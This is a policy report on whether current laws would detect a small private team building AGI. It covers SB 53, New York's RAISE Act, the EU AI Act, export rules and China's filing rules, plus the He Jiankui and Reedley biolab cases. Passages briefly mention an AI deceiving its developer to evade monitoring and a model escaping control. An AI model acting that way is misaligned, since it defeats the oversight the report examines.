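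These people might not know what the law forbids. Nobody can say in advance which idea will make AI much more efficient, so the draft treaty lets its technical body change the definition of restricted research. In urgent cases, the director could broaden the definition immediately for 30 days, so a student's project could become illegal from one day to the next. The ban on teaching and publishing would also apply to people who never train a model, and in the United States it would revive old conflicts over secrecy orders and whether computer code counts as speech. China, a one-party state, would help run the system and could interview foreign researchers. The system might last for decades, long enough for emergency powers to become routine.

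The drafters reply that the alternative is worse. If a company builds superintelligence that obeys it, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control the most powerful technology in history, with few ways to remove them. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and international oversight would reduce abuse. On small projects, they argue that a research ban could keep AI methods inefficient enough that governments would never have to monitor home computers.

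This last argument is the strongest because it makes privacy a reason for the ban. But it works only if the ban succeeds. If somebody found an efficient method anyway, the state would have a powerful reason to search homes, and it would already have lists of researchers, trained investigators and a legal definition it could extend. The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks, since a physicist can't build a bomb from published ideas and a gaming computer.

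Whether such powers could be justified depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is. In the discussion of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a defender of the plan says most of the disagreement with Krier, one of its critics, stems from different views on whether AI far more intelligent than people is possible. Someone who thinks it isn't would see no purpose in even mild restrictions on research.

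Plan A avoids policing ideas, but it creates a privacy problem. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the research centers would record everything researchers did there. Outside them, the most advanced models would be available only through data centers that two governments monitor. The operators would have to keep records of work in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to pandemics. Only older models would come with a guarantee that conversations weren't stored. As people come to rely on AI for medical, legal and political questions, such records could reveal more about them than their letters or phone calls do, and a government could use them to find its opponents.

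The team answers that most ordinary use would be low-risk and could stay private, and that openness restrains governments as well as companies. If the public can see how developers trained a model, a president or a chief executive can't easily give it secret loyalties. Courts and journalists could also check whether a regulator was punishing a company for its politics. This is a good argument about how governments treat AI companies, but a weaker one about the privacy of users whose conversations are on record.

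Someone working at home with a gaming card would keep far more freedom under Plan A than under the draft treaty. But if such a card turned out to be enough for dangerous AI, governments would face great pressure to start searching homes, and the method they were trying to contain would already be public.

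## Current AI laws applied to three small projects

The draft treaty and Plan A are only proposals. As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the United States, the European Union or China forbids a private team from trying to build AGI. Their duties to publish, register or report begin only when a project trains with enough compute, earns enough revenue, releases a model or buys certain chips abroad. A project that does none of these things can legally keep its work secret.

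Suppose the person with the gaming card, the team of five and the laboratory with 4,000 H100s all rely on savings or investors' money and have sold nothing.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains or begins to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The person with the gaming card would need 100,000 years to do that much computing, the team of five would need 1,000, and the laboratory would need two. Because the law counts the computing a developer intends to use, the laboratory would become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run planned to last two years.

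Starting from somebody else's weights probably doesn't change this. A model's compute total includes its original training, but a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much compute itself. A small team that adapts a huge downloaded model has not done so.

Frontier developers have fairly light duties. When they release a model, they must publish a short report with its release date, its intended uses and a way to contact them. They may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incidents include an AI deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Developers must report this even if they have never released the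 model, so in principle the rule could bring a secret project to the state's attention.

Companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a detailed safety plan and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use only internally. California can therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model if it belongs to a company with a large existing business.

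SSI has raised about $8 billion, but investment doesn't count as revenue, and the company has no product to sell. Nvidia's revenue would count only if Nvidia controlled SSI, and owning a stake is not enough to establish control. SSI therefore appears to be exempt from the stricter rules, even though it is one of the best-funded AGI projects in the world.

SB 53's fines, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to these large companies. If the laboratory trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and hid a critical incident, it would be breaking the law but could not be fined under it.

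### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed had no revenue test. It applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to revise it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original version would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final version, which she signed in March 2026, replaces the spending test with California's revenue test. It also cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align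 More Closely with California*.

The new test changes the outcome for a rich laboratory without a product. Running 4,000 H100s for two years costs $175 million at $2.50 an hour each. The laboratory would have counted as a large developer under the old test by the time it finished training a frontier model, but it could spend ten times as much under the new test without becoming one.

The final law creates something close to a public register of AGI projects. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must give the company's addresses and contacts and, if the company is privately held, name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

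A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a thousandth of the revenue that makes a company "large". None of the three example projects would have to file. Universities in New York are exempt when they do academic research, whatever the size of their models.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a light national standard. An executive order can't repeal either state law, but a court or Congress could set either one aside.

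### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's thresholds are much lower, but most duties apply only when a developer places a model on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can produce language, or make images or video from text. The team of five would just about reach that in a year. If it released such a model, it would have to document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A team that gave the model away under a truly open licence could skip most of the documentation.

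A team that improves someone else's model takes on these duties only if it adds more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, or ten years of computing on eight H100s.

The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the laboratory could reach that threshold in ten weeks. The developer of such a model must test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start. The Commission could therefore learn of the laboratory's model months before anyone outside could use it.

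The European Commission can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with no revenue can still be fined, unlike in California.

However, it might avoid the Act's requirements if it doesn't plan to release its model. The Act defines a "provider" as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. A laboratory that intends to sell its model in Europe should notify the Commission during training, but one that doesn't can argue that it isn't a provider. The two may have identical computers and code, so to tell them apart, officials would have to find out what their founders are planning.

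Under the Commission's guidelines, using a model privately can still count as placing it on the market if the internal work is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. But Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, notes that the law still isn't entirely clear about general-purpose models that a company uses only internally.

Unlike the two American states, the EU can also regulate a small model based on its abilities. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is still general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and it poses systemic risk if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The strictest rules would therefore apply to an AGI trained on a few chips if someone released it.

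But according to a footnote in the guidelines, until the Commission adopts new criteria, only training compute (or a large enough modification of a model that already poses systemic risk) can trigger the duty to notify. The developer of a tiny but superhuman model would therefore have to manage its risks, but would not have to tell the Commission that it existed.

Changes to the law may not help much with this. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments of July 2026 mainly postpone the rules for high-risk systems, ban some more uses of AI and give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and governments wanted the 10²⁵ threshold updated because tens of models would soon exceed it. The Commission had not committed to updating it.

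A single compute threshold can't both apply only to the leading companies and cover dangerous abilities as algorithms improve. Limiting it to the leading companies again would require raising it, and if it were set at 10²⁶ FLOP, the laboratory could train for two years before reaching it. But algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for dangerous abilities, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

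### American rules on chips and cloud computing

A government could learn about a project earlier if sellers had to identify their customers. Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that the United States already has such a system, because the Trump administration imposed bank-style "know your customer" rules on AI chipmakers in January 2026.

The rule itself is much narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker AI chips. The bureau, which runs American export controls, used to presume it would refuse a licence, but now considers each application separately if the exporter meets certain conditions. The exporter must describe how the buyer will screen remote users and secure the chips, and must name any intended remote users from China,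 Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out computing time, neither it nor its customers may pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

If the team of five were in Shanghai and bought eight H100s legally, the American government would receive a file about the purchase. A team in Chicago could buy the same chips from an American dealer without triggering any of these conditions. The rule also doesn't identify buyers of smuggled chips, because smugglers don't apply for licences.

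Renting chips leaves a similar gap. In January 2026, the bureau did not treat cloud computing as an export, so a foreign customer could use controlled chips over the internet without an export licence for the service. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 that month for a bill to let the bureau regulate such access. The bill is about foreign adversaries and would not create a register of Americans who rent chips.

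An earlier, broader proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, published in January 2024, would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify who their customers are. According to Blank Rome's *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing Know Your Customer*, the companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Even this proposal would not have required reports about Americans. Cloud companies know who pays them, and investigators with a warrant can ask, but the investigators first need a reason to suspect someone.

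President Biden's order of October 2023 asked American developers to report their largest training runs and set the general threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The two smaller projects would have fallen far below that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### China's filing rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require developers to file their algorithms and carry out a security assessment if they offer the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Most chatbots fit that description. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can demand an account of the training data and the algorithm. It can also order a provider that breaks the rules to correct the problem or suspend the service.

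These measures have no compute threshold, so a popular chatbot running on a single gaming card might require a filing. The laboratory could train a far more capable model without filing anything, because the measures exempt research and development that doesn't serve the public in China. They mainly address what citizens might read. Their effect on an AGI project that publishes nothing is much the same as in Europe.

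| Law | What triggers a duty | Who learns of the project | If the project stays silent | Which example it affects before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | The laboratory, if it starts a two-year run, but without a fine |
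| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two tests | Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering; large developers only | The same as in California |
| EU AI Act | Release in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP or for the most advanced abilities | European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | The laboratory, if it plans a European release |
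| American chip rule of January 2026 | A licensed export to China or Macau | Commerce Department | The exporter will probably not get a licence | Only a buyer in China or Macau |
| Chinese filing rules | Offering certain services to the Chinese public | Cyberspace Administration | An order to correct or suspend the service | None |

### An AGI that nobody has to report

Suppose the team of five finds the method Byrnes expects, uses it to train an AGI, and shows the AGI to nobody. Byrnes estimates that training would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or ten weeks on eight H100s.

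The training run was 5,000 times too small to fall under California's or New York's AI laws. The EU's duties don't apply yet because the team has released nothing. The export rule never applied if the team bought its chips from an American dealer. China's filing rules don't cover private research.

The team would not have to report to the state under SB 53 even if it became rich. An AGI that passed Byrnes's test would bring in a billion dollars a year, twice California's revenue threshold, but that threshold applies only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold. In the EU, by contrast, using the AGI to provide a service to customers would probably count as placing it on the market.

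The same compute test weakens the protection of informants, who are probably the best hope of finding a small project. SB 53 forbids developers who meet the 10²⁶ test to punish employees for reporting catastrophic risks, or to silence them by contract. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of safety incidents. A worried member of the team of five meets neither condition. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a violation, but building an AGI on eight chips isn't a violation.

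Other laws still apply to what people do with the model. Prosecutors can charge a team that uses an AI for fraud or hacking, and victims can sue for damages. A government that learns of a dangerous model may also have powers outside AI law. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. All of this requires the government to know about the model, which a duty to report is meant to ensure.

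### Why legislators spared small developers

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to alert the public to dangers from the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as requiring transparency first and collecting evidence for later regulation. Hochul expressed a similar aim in a statement quoted in Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*, where she spoke of "holding the biggest developers accountable".

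The European Commission also chose training compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily, and many of them need a simple way to tell whether the law applies. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure of ability. It originally proposed a lower threshold for general-purpose models, but raised it to 10²³ FLOP after concluding that the smaller models among its examples came from academics and nonprofits doing research, whom it did not mean to regulate.

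These are good reasons as long as the most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, as they generally have so far. A big company can easily produce a safety plan and quarterly risk reports, but the same work could take up much of a five-person team's time. If everyone with eight H100s had to file these documents, regulators would receive a large number of them about hospital research and photo editing.

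Critics reply that these laws treat AI too much like an ordinary product, such as a toaster, which can't harm customers until it is sold. An AI model can cause harm while its developer is still the only user, for instance if someone steals it or it escapes control, and a capable model can help build its successor. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Rules that start to apply at release come too late for these dangers.

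The revenue test is also weak because revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's research is, though it is a reasonable guide to whether the company can afford lawyers. The test is particularly unsuited to neolabs, which may sell nothing for years.

California's legislators anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state may then need another law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether "large frontier developer" still describes "well-resourced" developers, and a laboratory with $8 billion from investors is well resourced by any normal standard. However, nobody has to act on the department's recommendations.

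A test based on money raised or spent would cover SSI but still miss the team of five. A compute threshold low enough to cover the team would also cover a great many harmless projects. It would be better to add a duty to notify the government once a model shows certain abilities, such as doing most of an AI researcher's work, regardless of the model's size or whether anyone has released it. The EU could do part of this, because the Commission can add tests of ability to its criteria for systemic risk. Regulators would have to define the abilities carefully, and a secretive team could ignore the duty. But honest teams would know when to notify the government, and an informant could report a team's failure to do so as a violation.

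### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have considered the opposite approach. In spring 2025, Montana became the first place in the world to enact a "right to compute", according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*. The institute supports such laws and thinks people should be free to own and use computers unless the government can show a very good reason to stop them.

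The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases the freedom to use computing on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. Any state or local restriction on the private use of computing for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to laws limiting basic rights. "Computational resources" include hardware, software and algorithms, so the Act protects someone experimenting with a new learning method as well as someone who owns a graphics card.

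If Montana required everyone with eight H100s to obtain a permit, the state would have to show that the requirement served an interest "of the highest order" and that no milder measure would do. Preventing a catastrophe would surely qualify, but a court might find the requirement far too broad because most owners of eight H100s are doing nothing dangerous. A rule aimed at a particular dangerous ability would have a better chance of being upheld.

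The Act's examples of compelling interests include fraud, deepfakes and nuisances from data centers, such as noise. They don't include loss of control over AI, although the list isn't exhaustive. The Act does require companies that let AI control critical infrastructure to have a plan for managing the risks.

The Act's protection is limited. Montana's legislature can repeal it or override it with a later law. The Act does not affect federal law, so Congress could still require permits nationwide. It also protects only "lawful purposes". If the United States joined a treaty like MIRI's and made certain AI research a crime, the right to compute would not cover that research.

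The idea has spread through a legislative campaign. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, offers a model bill with much the same wording, the *Right to Compute Act*. New Hampshire considered a version in 2026, but it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. If many states passed such bills, any requirement to register small clusters of chips would probably have to come from the federal government.

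## Secret private research in biology: He Jiankui and the Reedley laboratory

No current AI law requires a small private team to report that it has built an AGI, so a government would probably find out only if somebody noticed and spoke up. Two private biology laboratories give some idea of how reliably that happens. Both left much more evidence than eight chips would, yet both escaped attention for a long time.

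### He Jiankui's team and its money

In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui produced the first babies with deliberately edited genes. He worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and had founded a DNA-sequencing company. He planned to make children resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter immune cells. He edited the embryos with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly simple tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Any change would also pass to the children's descendants, and scientists broadly agreed that nobody should try to make babies this way yet. Eight couples joined the experiment. One woman gave birth to twin girls in the autumn of 2018, and another woman later gave birth to the experiment's third child.

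MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) puts He Jiankui's team at ten people. Investigators from Guangdong province dated the team's beginnings to June 2016, almost two and a half years before the public heard of it.

Sources disagree about who funded the experiment. He Jiankui said he had used his savings and start-up money from his university. According to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019), investigators concluded that he had raised the funds on his own. But The Scientist's *CRISPR Babies Trial May Have Been Government Funded* describes documents in which he claimed government backing for the experiment. He had received state research grants and been selected for a prestigious national program for scientists, so he was well known to government funders.

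The university said it had known nothing, and he had been on leave since early 2018. The hospital named in his paperwork said its ethics committee had never met to discuss the experiment and the seven signatures on the approval were probably forged. The investigators agreed that the signatures were forged. They also found that he had sent other people to take the couples' blood tests, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. According to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, many of the fertility technicians and obstetricians probably did not know what they were taking part in.

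This official account suits the Chinese state, and the investigators published no evidence for it. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) quotes a text message in which He Jiankui said he had discussed the timing of his announcement with "Mayor Xie". Two people close to He Jiankui identified Xie as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district, who did not reply to Cohen's questions. The message is some evidence that a local official knew. The Harvard geneticist George Church thinks the government must have known all along, given its surveillance and how little He Jiankui hid. His argument is weaker, because it assumes that someone was using that surveillance to look for edited embryos.

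### Sixty people knew

Ryan Ferrell, who handled He Jiankui's public relations, counted about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening before the news broke. They included a Nobel laureate, business executives and leading scientists in China and the United States.

Stephen Quake, He Jiankui's former supervisor at Stanford, advised against the experiment, but when he heard in April 2018 that a woman was pregnant, he called it "quite an achievement". The Nobel laureate Craig Mello told He Jiankui that he was risking the child's health, and added, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." Michael Deem, his former doctoral supervisor at Rice University, sat in on a meeting where couples gave their consent. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who works on gene editing, berated him for half an hour or more in early 2018, when the experiment had already been under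 way for months. He Jiankui listened in silence and never contacted Porteus again.

None of them went public. The Associated Press's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) reports that some had not expected He Jiankui to go through with it. Porteus assumed that his own anger had been enough to stop him, and that another Stanford professor, William Hurlbut, was also talking him out of it. "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry," Porteus said. In Xconomy's *JK Told Me He Was Planning This*, Porteus says he could at least have called the others who were likely to know.

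*Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) adds other reasons. Scientists normally keep what colleagues tell them about unpublished work confidential, and those who don't may lose collaborators. There was also no obvious body to report to when the experiment was in another country. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposed creating one.

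Most of these people faced few consequences for their silence. Stanford cleared its three researchers without publishing details. Williams reports in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* that Rice held an ethics investigation of Deem, who left in 2020.

This is bad news for any plan that relies on informants to find small AGI projects. Suppose each of the 60 had independently had a 5% chance of going public. The chance that all of them stayed silent would have been

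0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%,

so 5% each is probably too high. Yet even at that rate, the chance that at least one of the other four members of a five-person team would report its founder is only

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%.

The calculation is crude because He Jiankui chose whom to tell, and these people influenced one another. A researcher who feared that a colleague's AI might kill millions of people could also be quicker to act than someone who feared for two babies. But the researcher would find it much harder to tell whether the danger was real, since a new learning algorithm, unlike a pregnancy, may look like many others that came to nothing. The cash rewards that Scher proposes would help with some informants, but none of the scientists He Jiankui told has said that money would have changed their mind.

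### A form for a scientific journal

He Jiankui revealed his experiment by trying to publish it. He wanted his paper in *Nature*, which requires authors to list any trial on human patients in a public registry. On 8 November 2018 he posted a description of the experiment in China's clinical trial registry, including genetic data on the twins. Ferrell had planned a careful announcement for after the paper came out and did not know about the posting.

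Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review had heard rumours about the work. After finding the registry entry, he published *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) on 25 November. Within hours the Associated Press published its own story, which reported that the twins had been born. He Jiankui had already let the agency into his laboratory and given it his manuscript, and it had shown copies to at least three senior American researchers in confidence. Undark's *With announcement of gene edited babies ethical questions abound* (2018) notes that Regalado questioned whether the agency should have kept the secret for so long.

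The registry's staff were the first to see He Jiankui's entry, and they rejected it the day he submitted it because of gaps in the consent process, research design and funding details, according to Sixth Tone's *Scientist Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment*. The registry requires trials to be registered before the first patient joins, and he was almost a year and a half late. But the entry stayed online, and for 17 days the world's first attempt to create gene-edited babies was treated only as an incomplete registration.

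There were many signs of the experiment, but few people were responsible for looking for them. The ethics committee should have stopped it, but He Jiankui apparently got around the committee with forged signatures. China's 2003 guidelines ruled out implanting an edited embryo, but they were not legally binding and made no one responsible for finding violations. Francis Collins, then head of the US National Institutes of Health, thought the foreign scientists had an ethical responsibility to speak up but not a legal one.

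After Regalado's story became public, the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article celebrating a "historical breakthrough", then deleted it as criticism spread. Four days after the story, the government ordered the team to stop work. The authorities reportedly seized the laboratory and its data in December, and He Jiankui's university fired him in January. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. According to *Human genome editing*, two embryologists, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, received lesser sentences. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* gives these as two years in prison for one and a suspended sentence of 18 months for the other.

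The crime was practising medicine without a licence.

### The warehouse in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a Californian town of 26,000 people, saw a garden hose sticking out of the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. She knocked and was let in. She found about 1,000 mice, freezers holding thousands of vials, and three women in lab coats packing boxes. Most of the vials had no label or a coded one, but a few had labels such as "HIV".

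The House Select Committee on the CCP published the most detailed account, *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, in 2023. The committee exists to examine threats from the Chinese Communist Party, and its report devotes many pages to the operator's Chinese connections. Its account of the discovery is based on court filings, emails and interviews with local officials.

The laboratory's operator, Jia Bei Zhu, was a Chinese citizen who had fled Canada after a court there ordered him and his associates to pay C$330 million for stealing cattle-breeding technology. He was living in the United States as "David He". His companies imported cheap COVID tests from China and sold them as American-made. The committee could not explain why that business needed mice or pathogens. It found signs that someone may have tested at least one pathogen on the mice, but nobody has shown that the laboratory did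 much research. Reedley is therefore a better example of an unnoticed laboratory than of a secret research program.

Zhu's laboratory could have been noticed earlier. In 2022 one of his customers sued him, and a court ordered an inspection of his previous site in Fresno. According to KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*, the inspectors found pathogens and toxins in refrigerators there, some of them in juice and soda containers. But the lawsuit was about faulty tests. Prosecutors say Zhu moved to Reedley and renamed the company to escape the lawsuit.

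His employees also knew something was wrong. He and his partner hired people without relevant experience, such as supermarket and childcare workers, who "would not ask any questions". Several testified that they kept quiet because they needed the job and were afraid of him.

### Five months to get a federal inspection

Harper reported what she had seen to the county and the FBI. Local officials say the FBI told her about two months later that it had closed its inquiry because it believed the building contained no weapons of mass destruction. The city then got a warrant and inspected the warehouse on 16 March 2023.

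It also asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, for help. According to local officials, CDC staff refused to speak to them and sometimes hung up. The agency sent inspectors on 2 May, after the town's congressman, Jim Costa, intervened. By then the team of five in the earlier examples could have carried out Byrnes's ten-week training run about twice.

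The inspectors listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, by reading the labels. They tested nothing, even after the city offered to pay. In an email, the CDC said that most of what it could identify was neither a serious threat to the public nor a "select agent", one of the especially dangerous germs and toxins that federal law tightly controls. When the city manager asked whether a terrorist could evade the CDC by peeling the label off a vial of deadly virus, an official reportedly answered that the agency would have no authority to test the vial. The committee thinks this is legally wrong and points out that the CDC tested suspected anthrax in 2001.

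Meanwhile the city had to get rid of everything in the laboratory. A veterinarian put down the mice in April under a court order. In July contractors removed more than 100 tons of general waste and 448 gallons of medical and biological waste. Local officials say they found a freezer labeled "Ebola" during this work. They emailed the CDC on the afternoon of 6 July and got a reply the next morning, but they had already destroyed the contents. Nobody had photographed the label. Without tests, no one can now determine what Zhu had.

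### Oversight that follows public money

Zhu had bought many of the pathogens from respected American laboratories, which had no duty to check the identity of someone buying pathogens outside the list of select agents. By contrast, Americans must show photo identification to buy certain cold medicines, because people can turn them into methamphetamine.

The committee traced the wider gap to how the United States regulated risky biology in 2023, when much of the oversight was a condition of federal funding. A university that took federal grants had to follow special rules for research that could make certain pathogens more dangerous, but a company using its own money was exempt unless it worked with select agents. The committee quoted a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, that this exemption covered even research to make potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous.

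Funding conditions are an easy way to regulate research because the funder already knows the researcher's name and can withhold the next payment. For AGI, they would cover academic laboratories but miss anyone living on savings or investors' money. Judging by He Jiankui's case, extending the rules to private money would not be enough unless funders also checked on the work. The Chinese state had funded his career, and his university could have asked him at any time what he was doing.

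### The trial and the garage in Las Vegas

Federal agents arrested Zhu in October 2023. In May 2026 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud, distributing misbranded medical devices and lying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about his identity. None of the charges was for keeping pathogens. He faces up to 31 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026). The judge was due to sentence him in August, but the sentencing was postponed so that he could ask for a new trial, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). It was delayed again in late October, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

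By then the police had found another suspected laboratory, in the garage of a house in Las Vegas. Someone who worked at the house tipped off investigators in early 2026, and a source told KTNV that they fell "deathly ill" after going into the garage. The police seized material that closely resembled the Reedley material, according to World Journal's *非製造生化武器 加州恐怖實驗室中國負責人被定這罪*. The FBI could no longer tell which pathogens were in the containers, but saw no threat to the neighbourhood.

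The house belonged to a Nevada company registered to David He, an alias that federal agents had exposed in 2023. The House committee had also published a receipt for setting up a "Nevada holding company" for Zhu's business, though that may have been a different company. Anyone who searched Nevada's business and property records for the alias could probably have found the house two years earlier, but apparently nobody was responsible for doing so. Officials also can't say how many similar laboratories exist, because there is no system for finding them.

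### How an AI project differs

| What there was to notice | Who had to act on it | Counterpart in a five-person AI project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pregnant patients and edited babies | Hospitals and health officials | None until the team uses or releases the model |
| Sixty outsiders who knew | Nobody, legally | Friends and former colleagues, probably fewer |
| A trial registration | The registry, which checked the paperwork | None, as no law makes the team register |
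| Pathogens from American suppliers | Nobody, unless they were select agents | Eight chips from a dealer |
| A hose and unsafe wiring | The city's building inspector | A server drawing 10 kilowatts, legal if properly wired |
| Faulty COVID tests | The FDA | None if the team sells nothing |

Both men had to deal with other people because they worked in biology. He Jiankui needed patients, embryologists and a clinic, and his experiment took at least nine months from embryo to baby. Zhu needed freezers, electricity, staff to clean the cages and customers for his tests. An AI team needs much less. Its experiments involve no patients and no materials that could leak and make people ill, and AI agents can do much of the work.

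Both men were also exposed partly because they wanted something from outsiders. He Jiankui filled in a form because he wanted recognition, and Zhu sold products to a buyer who sued him. Some AI researchers want recognition just as much, but the team Byrnes imagines would have no product to sell and would not need to publish in a journal.

A dangerous AI project would also be harder to recognize. Harper is not a biologist, but she could read "HIV" on a vial and see that the mice were sick. If she had found eight H100s in the warehouse instead, she could have cited the owner only for bad wiring. Specialists might do little better at first. The FBI looked for weapons of mass destruction and the CDC looked for labels, and each stopped when it found nothing it was responsible for. An AI team chooses its own file names, so inspectors who relied on those names would repeat the CDC's mistake of relying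 on labels.

Investigators of an AI project would have one advantage, though. Testing a vial takes a specialized laboratory and uses up some of the sample, and the city could not keep thousands of vials in failing freezers while federal agencies decided what to do. Investigators can copy files exactly in a few hours and store them cheaply, and many experts can then examine the same code and weights at once. This works only if the files still exist and investigators can read them. A team can delete or encrypt its work in minutes, whereas contractors took weeks to clear the warehouse.

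Prosecutors would also have fewer grounds for charges. A team that trains an AGI on its own chips, treats no patients, sells nothing and has never had to answer an official's questions would have committed none of the crimes for which courts convicted He Jiankui and Zhu.

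## American attempts to control private cryptography research

Cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, is a closer precedent than biology for a five-person AI project, which would need no patients, embryos or freezers. People can do cryptography research on an ordinary computer, and they produce ideas or software. From the 1970s until 2000, the American government tried to keep some of this work secret, or at least inside the country.

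Most of the pressure came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which reads foreign governments' messages and protects American ones. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the agency worried that foreign governments might adopt codes it couldn't break, notice weaknesses in the codes they already had, or learn how to attack American ones. American code machines also stayed in use for decades, so one published discovery could make a lot of expensive equipment unsafe.

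### How a secrecy order works

The government's oldest tool was the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force. A patent application has to explain the invention well enough for other specialists to copy it, and the Patent and Trademark Office sees the application before the public does. Examiners with security clearances compare every application with lists of sensitive technologies and show possible matches to the defense agencies. If the head of an agency believes that publication "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. The Patent Office can point out that the invention is already public, but the agency decides.

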